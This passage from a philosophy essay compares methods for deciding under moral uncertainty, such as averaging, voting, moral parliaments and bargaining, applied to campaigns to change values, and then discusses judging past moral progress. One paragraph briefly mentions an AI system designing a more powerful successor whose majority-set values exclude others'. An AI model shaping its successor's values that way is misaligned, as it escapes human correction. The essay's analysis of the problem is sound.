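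MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, a measure of how widely a theory's scores spread around their mean. They do this by dividing each theory's scores by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | |
| Standard deviation of the original scores | 4.19 | 4.64 | 1.63 | |
| Change D | +2.39 | −1.72 | −1.22 | 0.05 |
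| Change R | +0.72 | +0.65 | +1.22 | 0.82 |
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R wins easily, and doubling the original scores on T1 no longer helps D, because the standard deviation doubles too.

The argument for equalising variance is that incomparable theories should have equal influence when we have equal credence in them. An indifferent theory, on which all options are equally good, has no influence on the decision. If we plot each theory's scores as a point in space, with one axis per option, the distance from that point to the nearest indifferent theory is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores. Theories with equal standard deviations therefore have equal influence. Equalising the range doesn't achieve this. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 0.99 credence in a utilitarianism whose worst outcome is 10 billion lives of agony and 0.01 in a view on which every lie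 is absolutely wrong. If the ranges are equal, a lie on the second view is as bad as those 10 billion lives on the first. She then may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in the second view is one in a hundred million.

However, normalising over only the available options has the awkward result that a terrible option the campaigner would never choose can change her choice between the others. Suppose she gains a fourth option, to impose D's doctrine by force, which scores 0 on T1, −40 on T2 and −20 on T3. This greatly widens the spread of scores on T2 and T3, so dividing by the new standard deviations reduces how much those theories count against D. D now averages 0.76 and R only 0.41, so she switches from R to D.

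MacAskill and colleagues admit that their method has this feature. They could avoid it by normalising over all conceivable options, but nobody could calculate the result. The usual worry about such reversals is that a series of choices could lead someone in a circle to a worse version of what she started with. MacAskill and colleagues say that such arguments are "of dubious cogency", but MacAskill and Ord had used the same argument two years earlier against choosing the option most likely to be right.

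Factual uncertainty, which is always present when values change, causes further trouble. Christian Tarsney describes a case in which someone has a credence of 4/9 in one theory, on which A is worth 20 and C nothing. She has a credence of 5/9 in a second theory, on which the values depend on the facts. There is a 2/5 chance that A is worth 20 and C nothing, and a 3/5 chance of the reverse, so on the second theory A averages 8 and C averages 12. Normalising inflates this small preference for C until it matches the first theory's large preference for A, and C ranks higher because she has more credence in the second theory. She then learns that the facts are those on which the second theory favours C. Her credence becomes 4/7 in the first theory and 3/7 in the second, so A now ranks higher, although she has just lost a reason to choose it. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively suggest averaging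 over facts and theories in a single step, which avoids the reversal but discards any view about risk that a moral theory contains.

### Theories that only rank

Some theories may rank options without assigning them numbers. According to Kant, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but MacAskill and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to ask which gap is wider. For theories like this, they use a voting method called the Borda rule. An option's score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, and we average these scores across theories, weighting by credence as before.

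If T1, T2 and T3 only ranked the options, D would score 2 on T1 and −2 on each of the others, which averages −0.4. R would average 1.2 and the status quo −0.8, so R would still come first. D would come second, although the campaigner has a credence of 0.60 that the status quo is better than D. If R were not available, the status quo would rank above D.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer the Borda rule to methods that choose whichever option wins every head-to-head contest. With those methods, becoming more confident in a theory can lead to a choice that is worse according to that theory. But the Borda rule is sensitive to how we count options. In one of their cases, flicking a switch to divert a runaway train onto one person narrowly beats doing nothing. If the switch can go left or right with the same effect, and we count these as two options, doing nothing wins. They solve this by giving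 every option a size, so that two halves of an option count for no more than the whole. It is unclear how to assign sizes to possible changes in values, and the same question arises for variance.

Makins points out that many moral codes do not even rank acts. The Ten Commandments, for example, forbid some acts and require others without putting them in order, so we cannot apply averaging or the Borda rule to the Commandments as they stand.

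### Safety or upside

The choice of scale matters a great deal for the long-run future. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes between making humanity more likely to survive and making the future better if it does. He supposes that we have an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if we do, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would then add 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%), while perfecting the futures in which we survive would add 72% (80% × 90%). The 10% is partly a moral judgement. Someone might expect a common-sense utopia, a society like ours with plenty for everyone and without its worst flaws, and think it 95% as good as anything we could achieve. Survival would then add 19% and improvement 4%.

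Suppose, again with invented figures, that a safety-focused programme leaves a 10% chance of extinction, an 89% chance of a common-sense utopia and a 1% chance of the best feasible future. An upside-focused programme gives chances of 20%, 70% and 10% respectively. The table compares the programmes on three views, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 100. On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling as the future becomes larger or richer, while on an unbounded view it keeps growing.

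| View | Credence | Common-sense utopia | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, easily satisfied | 0.50 | 95 | 85.6 | 76.5 |
| Bounded, harder to satisfy | 0.25 | 50 | 45.5 | 45.0 |
| Unbounded | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 10.1 |
| Average | | | 54.4 | 52.0 |

The safety-focused programme has the higher average. But suppose the three views agree instead on the value of a common-sense utopia, set at 1. The best feasible future is then worth about 1.05 on the first view, 2 on the second and 1,000 on the third. The safety-focused programme then averages 3.4 and the upside-focused one 25.8.

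Fixing the scale by extinction and the best feasible future is a form of range normalisation, and MacAskill and colleagues reject all such methods as accounts of what is really at stake. In their example, one theory counts only humans and another also counts animals. It is natural to say that 100 people are worth 100 on both theories, and that 800 animals add 400 on the second. If we rescale the theories to have the same range, the people are worth only 20 on the second theory, as though anyone who came to care about animals had to care less about humans. Likewise, with the values in the table above, someone who moved from the first view to the unbounded one would have to conclude that a common-sense utopia was worth about a thousandth of what she had thought, even though she had learned only that much better futures were possible.

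New empirical discoveries can also distort this scale. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If astronomers found that humanity could settle far more of the universe than we had thought, that future would become more valuable on the unbounded view. Saving any given number of lives would then count for less on that view's rescaled scores, even though nobody's moral opinions had changed.

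### When an unlikely theory dominates

Matching the views at the common-sense utopia avoids these results, but it gives the unbounded view enormous influence. If the campaigner kept the same ratio of credence between the two bounded views, a credence of about 1 in 1,300 in the unbounded view would be enough for the upside-focused programme to win.

The problem affects R as well. Suppose the campaigner remembers a fourth theory, T4, on which any organised attempt to change other people's values is terribly wrong and scores −10,000. She gives T4 a credence of only 0.001. If its units are comparable with those of the other theories, it subtracts 10 from both averages, and R falls from 2.75 to about −7.25. Averaging then implies that she should do nothing, even though R was good on every theory she had listed before.

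Philosophers call this fanaticism. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) likens it to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises to create an astronomical amount of value if you hand over your wallet. If the promise is large enough, paying has a higher expected value than refusing, however little you believe him.

Infinite stakes are a further problem for averaging. MacAskill and Ord imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, on which lying is worth +9.9, and has 1% credence in an absolutist view on which a lie is infinitely wrong. The average value of lying is therefore minus infinity. He should also have some credence in a view on which failing to save the lives is infinitely wrong, and then the average is undefined. The same will be true of nearly any option anyone considers.

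MacAskill and Ord's main reply is that factual uncertainty raises the same problem. We cannot completely rule out an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers, so whatever solves the problem for factual uncertainty should also solve it for moral uncertainty. Baker doubts that the solutions transfer. One solution caps the utility a rational person can assign to any outcome, but some moral theories have no cap. On the total theory, each additional happy life adds as much as the one before, so any credence in that theory brings back unlimited stakes. If we cap its scores, we have described a different theory, and the campaigner may still give the original some credence. Another proposal replaces ordinary infinity with infinite numbers that obey better arithmetic. This makes the averages defined, but a small fraction of an infinite number is still larger than any finite one. Baker also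 argues that neither aversion to risk nor excluding theories that we know to be false is a straightforward solution.

Another reply is to treat absolutist theories as rankings without numbers. By the Borda rule, Doug should lie, because 99% of his credence favours lying. This doesn't help with theories whose stakes are very large but finite, such as the unbounded view or T4.

MacAskill and Ord also suggest that Doug may be unsure how the theories compare. On a second possible scale, the theories agree about how bad a lie is but not about the value of a life. Utilitarianism holds that lying to save the ten lives is, on balance, worth 99 times as much as avoiding the lie, so on this scale the utilitarian case for lying is 99 times as strong as the absolutist objection. Doug should lie if his credence in utilitarianism on this scale is at least a 99th of his credence in absolutism, or about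 1 in 10,000. The verdict is sensible, but it is still fanatical because it depends on an improbable scale with enormous stakes, this time in favour of lying.

Normalisation removes the problem. If the campaigner equalises the variance of all four theories, T4 subtracts only about 0.002 from the average for R, and it would subtract the same amount whether the wrong were worth −10 or −10 billion. Baker finds this insensitivity unacceptable, because sensitivity to the stakes was the reason to prefer averaging to following one's favourite theory. MacAskill and colleagues partly avoid this objection by normalising only when theories are incomparable, but then fanaticism returns wherever theories can be compared. Baker concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness is considerably less plausible than rivals that avoid fanaticism. One such rival may be a moral parliament, in which imagined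 delegates for each theory bargain and vote.

Makins argues that the difficulties with numbers, scales and swamping all arise because the method takes its numbers from moral theories and leaves out what the person wants, whereas decision theory tells people how best to pursue what they want. He proposes that the campaigner ask how strongly she would desire D if she supposed that T1 were true, do the same for the other theories, and then average those desires. The desires are all hers, so they share a scale. She need not desire anything infinitely, and she can strongly desire to keep a commandment even if it comes with no number.

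This may be a good account of how a person can choose rationally, but it is less suited to judging whether a change in values is an improvement. Two campaigners with identical credences could reach opposite verdicts on D because one would care less than the other if T2 turned out to be true.

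## Letting moral theories vote and bargain

Averaging is difficult when theories share no unit of value, and an unlikely theory with enormous stakes can swamp the rest. A real parliament avoids both problems because its members can reach decisions without agreeing on how to measure value, and a party with one seat has one vote however strongly its member feels. Nick Bostrom applied this idea, which he had developed with Toby Ord, to a single undecided person in a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* He called it a metaphor that was probably not exactly right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) later set it out in full.

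### How the parliament works

In a moral parliament, each theory has imaginary delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. If the campaigner's parliament has 100 seats, T1 has 40 delegates, T2 has 35 and T3 has 25. The delegates bargain by trading votes on one question for votes on another, proposing new options, or agreeing to back a compromise. They then vote, and the campaigner does what they decide.

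Each delegate only needs to know how the options score on one theory, so doubling T1's scores changes nothing. If T1 turns out to have two versions that agree about D and R, the same 40 delegates still vote the same way. T4, on which any organised attempt to change other people's values scores −10,000, gets one seat in a thousand, as it would if the score were −10.

Stakes still affect the outcome, but only through trades between delegates. Bostrom imagines someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates get their way on most questions. The utilitarian delegates give up their influence on those questions in return for concessions on the few they care about most. The person might then live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival.

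An ordinary majority vote would prevent such trades, because 90 egoists never need to offer 10 utilitarians anything. Newberry and Ord therefore favour proportional chances voting, a lottery in which an option's probability of winning equals its share of the votes. The utilitarians' ten votes then carry a 10% chance of winning, so the egoists have a reason to bargain for them. But the lottery will sometimes pick an option that nearly every delegate opposes. Bostrom's remedy, which Newberry and Ord keep, is to have the delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, while the option with the most votes always wins. Members of a real parliament would soon notice, but we can stipulate that imaginary ones do not.

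Newberry and Ord illustrate the method with Kira, who is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals does, and 20% in an absolute rule against pork. If she followed the theory she finds most likely, she would order the pie, which she would enjoy most. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. But 60 delegates strongly oppose the pie, 10 strongly oppose the clams and none strongly oppose the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry.

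### A deal that every delegate prefers

Suppose the campaigner thinks of another option, H, which is to teach D's doctrine subject to later review. H scores +6 on T1 and +1 on each of the other theories. The lottery in the table is the vote that would take place without a deal. T1's delegates would vote for D and the other delegates for R, so D would win with probability 0.40 and R with 0.60.

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | Average weighted by credence |
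|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 40 | 35 | 25 | |
| Change D: spread one doctrine | +10 | −8 | −2 | 0.70 |
| Change R: improve how people reflect | +3 | +3 | +2 | 2.75 |
| Change H: teach the doctrine, subject to review | +6 | +1 | +1 | 3.00 |
| Lottery: 0.40 D, 0.60 R | +5.8 | −1.4 | +0.4 | 1.93 |

The lottery is worth 5.8 to T1's delegates (0.40 × 10 + 0.60 × 3), −1.4 to T2's and 0.4 to T3's. H is better than the lottery on all three theories, so the delegates should agree to vote for it. In an ordinary majority vote, the 60 delegates for T2 and T3 would have passed R, which they prefer to H. T1's delegates have bargaining power only because the lottery gives D a 40% chance.

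H also has the highest expected choiceworthiness, but that result assumes the two theories' units are equal, which the parliament's result does not. The parliament's result instead depends on delegates keeping their promises. A T1 delegate who broke the agreement and voted for D would shift one percentage point of probability from H to D, a gain of 0.04 on T1. T2's delegates would have a similar reason to break it and vote for R.

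The trick with the draw can also backfire. Suppose nobody had thought of H, and R came in two versions, one slightly better according to T2 and the other slightly better according to T3. If the T2 and T3 delegates expect a draw, they have little reason to unite behind one version, since D's chance is 40% either way. The votes would then split 40, 35 and 25, and D would win although the other 60 delegates think it makes the world worse.

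Newberry and Ord argue that parliaments find compromises better than averaging does. Suppose A is worth 10 on one theory and 0 on another, B is the reverse, and C is worth 4 on both. Averaging never recommends C, whatever the credences and however we compare the theories' units, because either A or B always has a higher average. A parliament might choose C, but it is hard to see how it could under proportional chances voting if the delegates go by expected value. With equal credences, a vote between A and B gives each an even chance of winning, which is worth 5 on each theory, so both sides would reject C unless they disliked risk.

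### Bargaining and its fallback

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and use the standard mathematical theory of bargaining, due to John Nash. The theory needs a fallback, meaning what happens if the parties fail to agree. If d1 is the value of the fallback on T1, and so on, the rule is to choose the option with the highest value of

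N(A) = (CW1(A) − d1)^P(T1) × (CW2(A) − d2)^P(T2) × … × (CWn(A) − dn)^P(Tn)

among the options that are no worse than the fallback on any theory. So we take each theory's gain over the fallback, raise it to the power of the credence in that theory, and multiply the results. Doubling the scores on T1 multiplies every option's total by 2^0.40 and leaves their order unchanged. Splitting a theory into two identical versions makes no difference either, because the exponents add up to the old one.

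The rule favours options with a reasonable gain on every theory, because a very small gain on one theory greatly lowers the product. Choosing the option with the highest product is equivalent to choosing the one with the highest average logarithm of the gains, so each additional unit of gain on the same theory counts for less.

If the campaigner's fallback is the status quo, the product for R is 3^0.40 × 3^0.35 × 2^0.25, or about 2.71. For H it is 6^0.40 × 1^0.35 × 1^0.25, or about 2.05. D is ruled out because it is worse than the status quo on T2 and T3. So bargaining selects R, although the parliament selected H from the same scores. The table shows how the choice depends on the fallback. An option is undominated if no other option is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one.

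| Fallback | Value on T1, T2, T3 | Product for R | Product for H | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0, 0, 0 | 2.71 | 2.05 | R |
| Worst score on any option | 0, −8, −2 | 5.08 | 5.81 | H |
| Worst score on any undominated option | 3, −8, −2 | 0 | 4.41 | H |
| Lottery: 0.40 D, 0.60 R | 5.8, −1.4, 0.4 | ruled out by T1 | 0.63 | H |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also allow the parties to agree on a lottery, but this changes little here. With the status quo as the fallback, the best agreement is roughly a 93% chance of R and a 7% chance of H. With the 40–60 lottery as the fallback, it is roughly a 94% chance of H and a 6% chance of D.

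Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the bargaining is only a metaphor, so there is no fact about what would happen if it failed. They suggest picking the fallback that makes the bargaining theory's verdicts most satisfactory. For someone deciding whether to campaign at all, the status quo seems the natural fallback, but it gives every theory a veto over change. If the campaigner has any credence in T4, no possible change is at least as good as the status quo on every theory, so she must do nothing. This is the same fanaticism that was a problem for averaging, since a theory with very little credence can decide the outcome. If the fallback is instead the 40–60 lottery, T4's delegate could insist on no more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance that she does nothing.

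Greaves and Cotton-Barratt dislike the rule's attitude to risk. In their example, James is torn between giving to reduce poverty and giving to help animals. Many people in his position want to split the money. The bargaining rule can recommend a split, but it rates tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to the winner as equally good, and few people who want to split would accept that. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. By the published version of 2024, they thought it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior, as Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) report in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*.

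### Dividing the budget

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* derives the fallback from an analogy with a market, in which each theory has an agent who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. An investment banker with 60% credence that she should fund global health, and 40% that she should fund work for future generations, would give 60% of her donations to global health and 40% to future generations. Averaging would nearly always send everything to one cause. If, according to each theory, a dollar did five times as much good in its preferred cause as in the other, and the two theories' units of good were equal, all of her money would go to global health.

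Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explored a similar idea, which Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant develop into what they call the moral marketplace. Agents may spend their shares as they like, but they can also make contracts that benefit both sides. In one case, Jane is torn equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. If half her money goes to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, the effects cancel and the result is worth 0 on both theories. If both agents agree to pay for malaria nets instead, the result is worth 3 on each.

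Campaigns to change values can cancel out in the same way, since people with opposed doctrines often spend money undoing each other's work. Suppose D and R each achieve results in proportion to the money the campaigner spends on them. Dividing her budget 40–60 is then worth 5.8, −1.4 and 0.4, the same as the lottery. The agents would do better to pool their money. The formula used by Kaczmarek and colleagues, which leaves out the credence exponents, puts about 96% of the budget into H and 4% into D.

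But persuasion is rarely proportional to spending, and 40% of a campaign might change nobody's mind. For choices that cannot be divided, Lloyd gives each agent a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in its theory, and lets the agents trade before the draw. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a person with 10% credence that he should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others. The agents have nothing to trade, so the model gives a 10% chance of pushing. One of the three authors finds it plausible to act on such a draw, and another finds it wildly unattractive. The paper leaves open the alternative of taking the option with the highest chance, which here means not pushing. That alternative resembles Bostrom's trick, because the agents still bargain as if the draw were real.

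All of these methods ignore some information that seems relevant. Suppose the campaigner replaces T2 with a theory that is identical except that every difference in value is a hundred times larger. Under the property-rights approach, this changes nothing. Lloyd accepts the result and denies that differences in value can be compared across theories at all. Yet most people seem to make such comparisons when they say that eating meat would be far worse if animals had rights. Lloyd's explanation is that the wrongness of killing an animal would then be a larger fraction of the wrongness of some benchmark act, such as killing a human, which requires comparisons only within each theory.

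### A simulated parliament

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built software, the *Moral Parliament Tool*, that runs such parliaments. Users assign delegates to worldviews, which combine a moral theory with an attitude to risk, then choose among 19 hypothetical charitable projects and several decision methods. The developers ran a parliament modelled on a 2019 survey of people in the effective altruism movement, about two-thirds of them utilitarians, and the results depended heavily on the decision method. Following the favourite theory concentrated the money on large-scale risks to humanity, while averaging split it between shrimp welfare and reducing risks from AI. Nash bargaining and the marketplace spread it most widely.

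None of the projects aims purely to change values. The closest is the Cassandra Fund, which raises public awareness of threats to humanity's survival so that safety laws will pass. At the default settings, success would do more than a thousand times as much good as the tuberculosis project, but the fund did poorly under averaging, Nash bargaining and approval voting, in which delegates vote for every option they find acceptable. When the developers made success ten times more valuable, averaging and Nash bargaining favoured the fund, but approval voting still did not. The fund's result therefore depended on both the method and a guess about the value of the future.

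Rethink Priorities has also applied the tool to movement building, which is closer to changing values, but it offers that model only as a template and does not endorse some of its main settings. Users set each theory's number of delegates by hand, and that number stays the same whatever the parliament funds. But a successful campaign to change values would change how many delegates each theory deserves.

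### Threats and circular choices

Delegates who can bargain can also threaten. The option of imposing D's doctrine by force scored 0 on T1, −40 on T2 and −20 on T3. T1's delegates much prefer D, but they could announce that they will vote for force unless everyone else backs D. If they carried out the threat, the lottery would be worth 0.40 × −40 + 0.60 × 3 = −14.2 on T2 and −6.8 on T3. D is worth −8 on T2 and −2 on T3, so the other delegates would give in. T1's 40 delegates would get everything they want by threatening something that is bad even by their own standards.

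The usual answer is to stipulate that delegates do not make threats, but then the parliament no longer follows from how rational negotiators would behave. Nash bargaining with a fixed fallback avoids the problem, because no party can alter what happens if talks fail. Setting the fallback at each theory's worst score on any option does not help, though. Once force is available, the worst scores become 0, −40 and −20, and the choice switches from H to D without anyone threatening anything. This is why Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prefer to count only undominated options. Force is no better than the status quo on any theory, so it is not counted.

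A parliament's majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose the campaigner gives equal credence to three theories and is comparing three sets of values that her society might hold, A, B and C. From best to worst, T1 ranks them A, B, C; T2 ranks them B, C, A; and T3 ranks them C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer C to A, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer A to B. If society starts with A and she follows the majority on one pair at a time, she will help to move it to C, then to B, and then back to A, so three campaigns will leave society with the values it started with.

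Newberry and Ord call this intransitivity a major theoretical defect and connect it to the parliament's resistance to fanaticism. Nick Beckstead has shown that any method for handling uncertainty must have one of three faults. Either tiny chances of vast gains dominate, even vast gains cannot outweigh a small loss of probability, or the method's rankings are intransitive.

Bargaining over decisions separately can give a worse result even without a circle. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense view. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one but strongly favours the work on extinction. Common sense slightly favours the homeless but strongly opposes the killing. If Jenny bargains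 over the two choices separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she bargains over them together, she should let the two die and fund the work on extinction, a combination worth 9 out of a possible 10 on both views.

Combining every decision of a lifetime into one would solve the problem, but nobody could do the calculation. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both matters together, so she should. This rule is sensible for one person's choices, but the results of a campaign to change values depend on later choices that the campaigner cannot make for other people.

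### Voting on the next parliament

A successful change in values alters the credences of the people who decide next, so the delegates are voting partly on how many seats each theory will have in the next parliament. Researchers have discussed a version of this problem, called ensemble stability, in which an AI system whose values are set by a vote among several value systems is designing a more powerful successor. A majority can vote for a successor that leaves out everyone else's values.

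The campaigner's delegates have a good reason not to exclude each other. Suppose the next generation faces the same choice among D, R and H. A parliament with only T1 delegates would choose D, and one without any would choose R. If each side tries to exclude the other, and the delegates expect a random draw to decide the vote, the result is a 0.40 chance of D and a 0.60 chance of R. All of them prefer H to that gamble, but only a parliament that includes everyone would choose H. So their reason to compromise on the policy is also a reason to keep every theory represented.

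This protection is weaker than it looks, because the delegates believe in a draw that never takes place. If bargaining breaks down, the option with the most votes wins, and the 60 delegates for T2 and T3 can remove T1 for good. The next parliament could correct an ordinary unfair decision, but it would have no delegates who wanted to reverse this one.

The same difficulty affects H. People who review the doctrine after a generation of teaching will mostly have grown up with it. The campaigner's scores are supposed to take this into account, but H can score 6, 1 and 1 only if reviewers can keep the parts of the doctrine that are good on T1 and remove most of what is bad on T2 and T3. If the review only had some fixed chance of keeping D and otherwise replaced it with R, H would be another lottery between D and R, and the deal would not work. No such lottery is better than the 40–60 one on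 all three theories, because changing the odds to raise the score on T1 would lower the scores on T2 and T3.

Lloyd's approach makes it easy, perhaps too easy, for delegates to agree on a review. Each theory's agent is certain that the theory is true and therefore that an honest inquiry will confirm it. In Lloyd's example, two agents each expect 900 from a compromise and 1,000 if an infallible oracle first tells them which theory is right, so each would give up as much as 100 to consult it. In the same way, T1's delegates would accept a review because they expect the doctrine to pass, and T2's because they expect it to fail. At least one group is wrong, and if the review is biased towards the doctrine, T2's delegates have been misled about what they agreed to.

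It is also unclear whether a promise to hold a review can bind anyone. Lloyd argues that a person should not be governed by the "dead hand" of her past credences, but should do whatever the agents would have agreed on if she had always had her present ones. If teaching the doctrine raises credence in T1 from 0.40 to 0.90, T2's agent has a much smaller share in the recalculated bargain and may no longer have enough to secure the review. The agents do not foresee this because Lloyd stipulates that they believe their contracts will be enforced, so the arrangement, like the draw, depends on a false belief.

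Lloyd's rule is attractive for an individual who has changed her mind for good reasons, since it would be odd to honour a debt to a theory she now rejects. It is much less attractive when the change in credence results from the campaign that the review was meant to check. T2's delegates would do better to insist that the review happen before most people have been taught the doctrine, or that people who were never taught it do the review.

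## Judging past moral change with hindsight

Few living people grew up in a country where slavery was legal or women could not vote, so most people who judge the abolition of slavery or votes for women today were raised to accept them. Nearly everyone regards both reforms as improvements, and is surer of this than of any moral theory. People who campaign for a new change often appeal to this confidence by pointing out that respectable opinion once opposed the abolitionists too. How much this confidence supports a new change depends on where it comes from.

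### The circularity argument

In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that prevailing views on slavery, civil rights, democracy and the position of women seem to have improved over the last few hundred years. But they think this is weak evidence that values reliably tend to improve. The process that produced modern values also produced the people who now judge it, so it is trivially true that history has moved towards the values those people hold.

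A toy model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a society has answers to a long list of yes-or-no moral questions, and that in each century every answer has a probability q of flipping for no good reason. On average, the share of its answers from k centuries ago that match today's is

M(k) = 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2q)^k

If q is 0.1, the share is 55% for ten centuries ago, 66% for five, 82% for two and 90% for one. People living now would see a thousand years of moral progress that sped up towards the present, even though the society's values had only drifted. Someone from ten centuries ago who could see the future would see an equally long decline.

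The past would look worse the further back we go even if values had only drifted at random, so this pattern is not evidence of improvement. Wide agreement between societies that had not influenced each other would be some evidence, because two societies whose values drifted separately for long enough would agree on only about half of yes-or-no moral questions. False factual predictions by a reform's opponents would also be some evidence, because we can check them without relying on modern values.

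Some people doubt that any evidence could help us judge past moral change. *Vindicating moral progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) explains that a claim of progress has to establish what would make a change progress and whether any change has met that standard. Moral nihilists, who think nothing is good or bad, have no such standard, so they cannot call abolition progress. Their view makes little difference to the campaigner of the earlier sections, because a theory that ranks no option above another doesn't affect her decision. Sceptics who think that moral truths exist but that nobody can know them are a bigger problem for her, because if they are right, she has no reason to hold one set of credences rather than another.

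### Measuring progress by the problems it solves

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks we can recognise progress without knowing where it leads, much as a patient can tell that a fever has gone without having an ideal of perfect health. *A method for moral progress* (Kitcher, 2022) draws on the abolition of slavery, the expansion of opportunities for women and the growing acceptance of same-sex love. He calls this "progress from" a problem, rather than progress towards a goal. The problem may be exclusion, where the oppressed complain and others ignore them, or false consciousness, where the oppressed have absorbed their society's judgments and don't complain. According to the abstract in LMU Munich's *The Munich Lectures in Ethics 2019* (2019), he denies that there are moral truths for people to discover. He thinks past progress was mostly blind and could easily have gone differently.

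Kellogg's (2022) review of Kitcher's *Moral Progress* lists the principles of Kitcher's method. A situation is problematic on its face if someone resents that accepted morality permits it. People then consider the complaint in an ideal conversation, in which everyone with a stake is represented, proposals must be consistent with the best available information, and participants engage with one another's perspectives. A change is progressive if people would keep it through an indefinite series of such conversations.

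Abolition does well by Kitcher's standard, because enslaved people resented slavery and it is hard to imagine people endorsing it in a conversation that fully included them. But slaveholders resented abolition, and the method favours the enslaved only because it requires participants to take each other's complaints seriously. An ancient aristocrat who thought that slaves' complaints did not matter would have rejected both the method and its result. Kitcher's standard is therefore still partly circular, but it requires us to assume only that complaints count whoever makes them, rather than the whole of modern morality.

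One of the commentators in Kitcher's book objects that moral progress has mostly happened because dominated people eventually seized some power. Kellogg quotes a line about women's suffrage from a television documentary: "They didn't give us the vote. We took it." If this is right, a reform's success is no sign that it would survive an ideal conversation. Kitcher can accept that, since he regards the exclusion of the suffragists as an error that a better method would correct.

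The suffrage campaign also provides some of the evidence that the drift model requires. Some opponents argued that women were too delicate for politics. As Kellogg recounts, women surged into the American workforce towards the end of the First World War, which undercut the claim that they were too fragile or mentally unfit. The Nineteenth Amendment gave women the vote in 1920. People could have seen that the claim about fitness was false whatever they thought about equality. Someone who believed that each household should have a single vote would have been unmoved, but his side would have lost one of its most popular arguments.

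### Experiments, inclusion and familiar ideals

In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that people can improve their moral principles by testing them in "experiments in living". Every society that ended slavery, including Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, then had to try some system of free labour. Freed people fought over its terms, and Anderson thinks their challenge was critical in shaping how others understood freedom. She argues that people are more likely to correct a systematic moral bias when everyone affected helps to design the experiment and interpret its results. Under slavery, the masters' interpretations were nearly the only ones with any influence.

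The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* summarises another lecture, in which Anderson starts with the life of John Newton, the slave-ship captain who later wrote "Amazing Grace". Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade while he took part in it. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. He had seen the conditions on board for himself, so ignorance of them cannot explain his earlier view.

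Anderson uses Newton's case to show how a social movement can change a person's conscience. Conformity could also explain this, since Newton changed his mind around the same time as other people. But his old opinion had protected his livelihood, and his new one required him to admit a terrible wrong. A change of mind that goes so strongly against someone's interests is better evidence of improvement than one that serves them.

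In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell focus on inclusion, the recognition that more beings have moral standing. They cite the growth of human rights, the rising status of animals and the idea that we have some obligations to everyone. They also argue that people include outsiders more readily when they feel safe and exclude them when they see a threat of disease, violence or competition, so their theory can explain reversals as well as advances. However, using inclusion as a test of progress requires a prior view about who deserves to be included. In the dispute over abortion, for example, one side wants to include the fetus and the other wants women to have full standing.

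Michele Moody-Adams, in *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), argues that progress in moral belief usually comes from a deeper understanding of concepts people already have, rather than from new ones. The British abolitionists' emblem of 1787 showed a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" With it, they appealed to an ideal of brotherhood that Christians already professed. This is a good answer to the circularity argument, because the abolitionists judged slavery by standards their opponents shared, and we don't need to bring in our own. But people can apply the same ideal in different ways. Slaveholders also quoted the Bible and appealed to the equally familiar ideal of secure property.

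### Is agreement evidence of moral truth?

Michael Huemer replies to the circularity argument more boldly than any of these writers. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he argues that values have become more liberal because liberalism is objectively correct. By liberalism he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. Changes in this direction include the end of legal slavery in every country, the retreat of judicial torture, votes for women and the fall of colonial empires. Europe's murder rate also fell, from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today.

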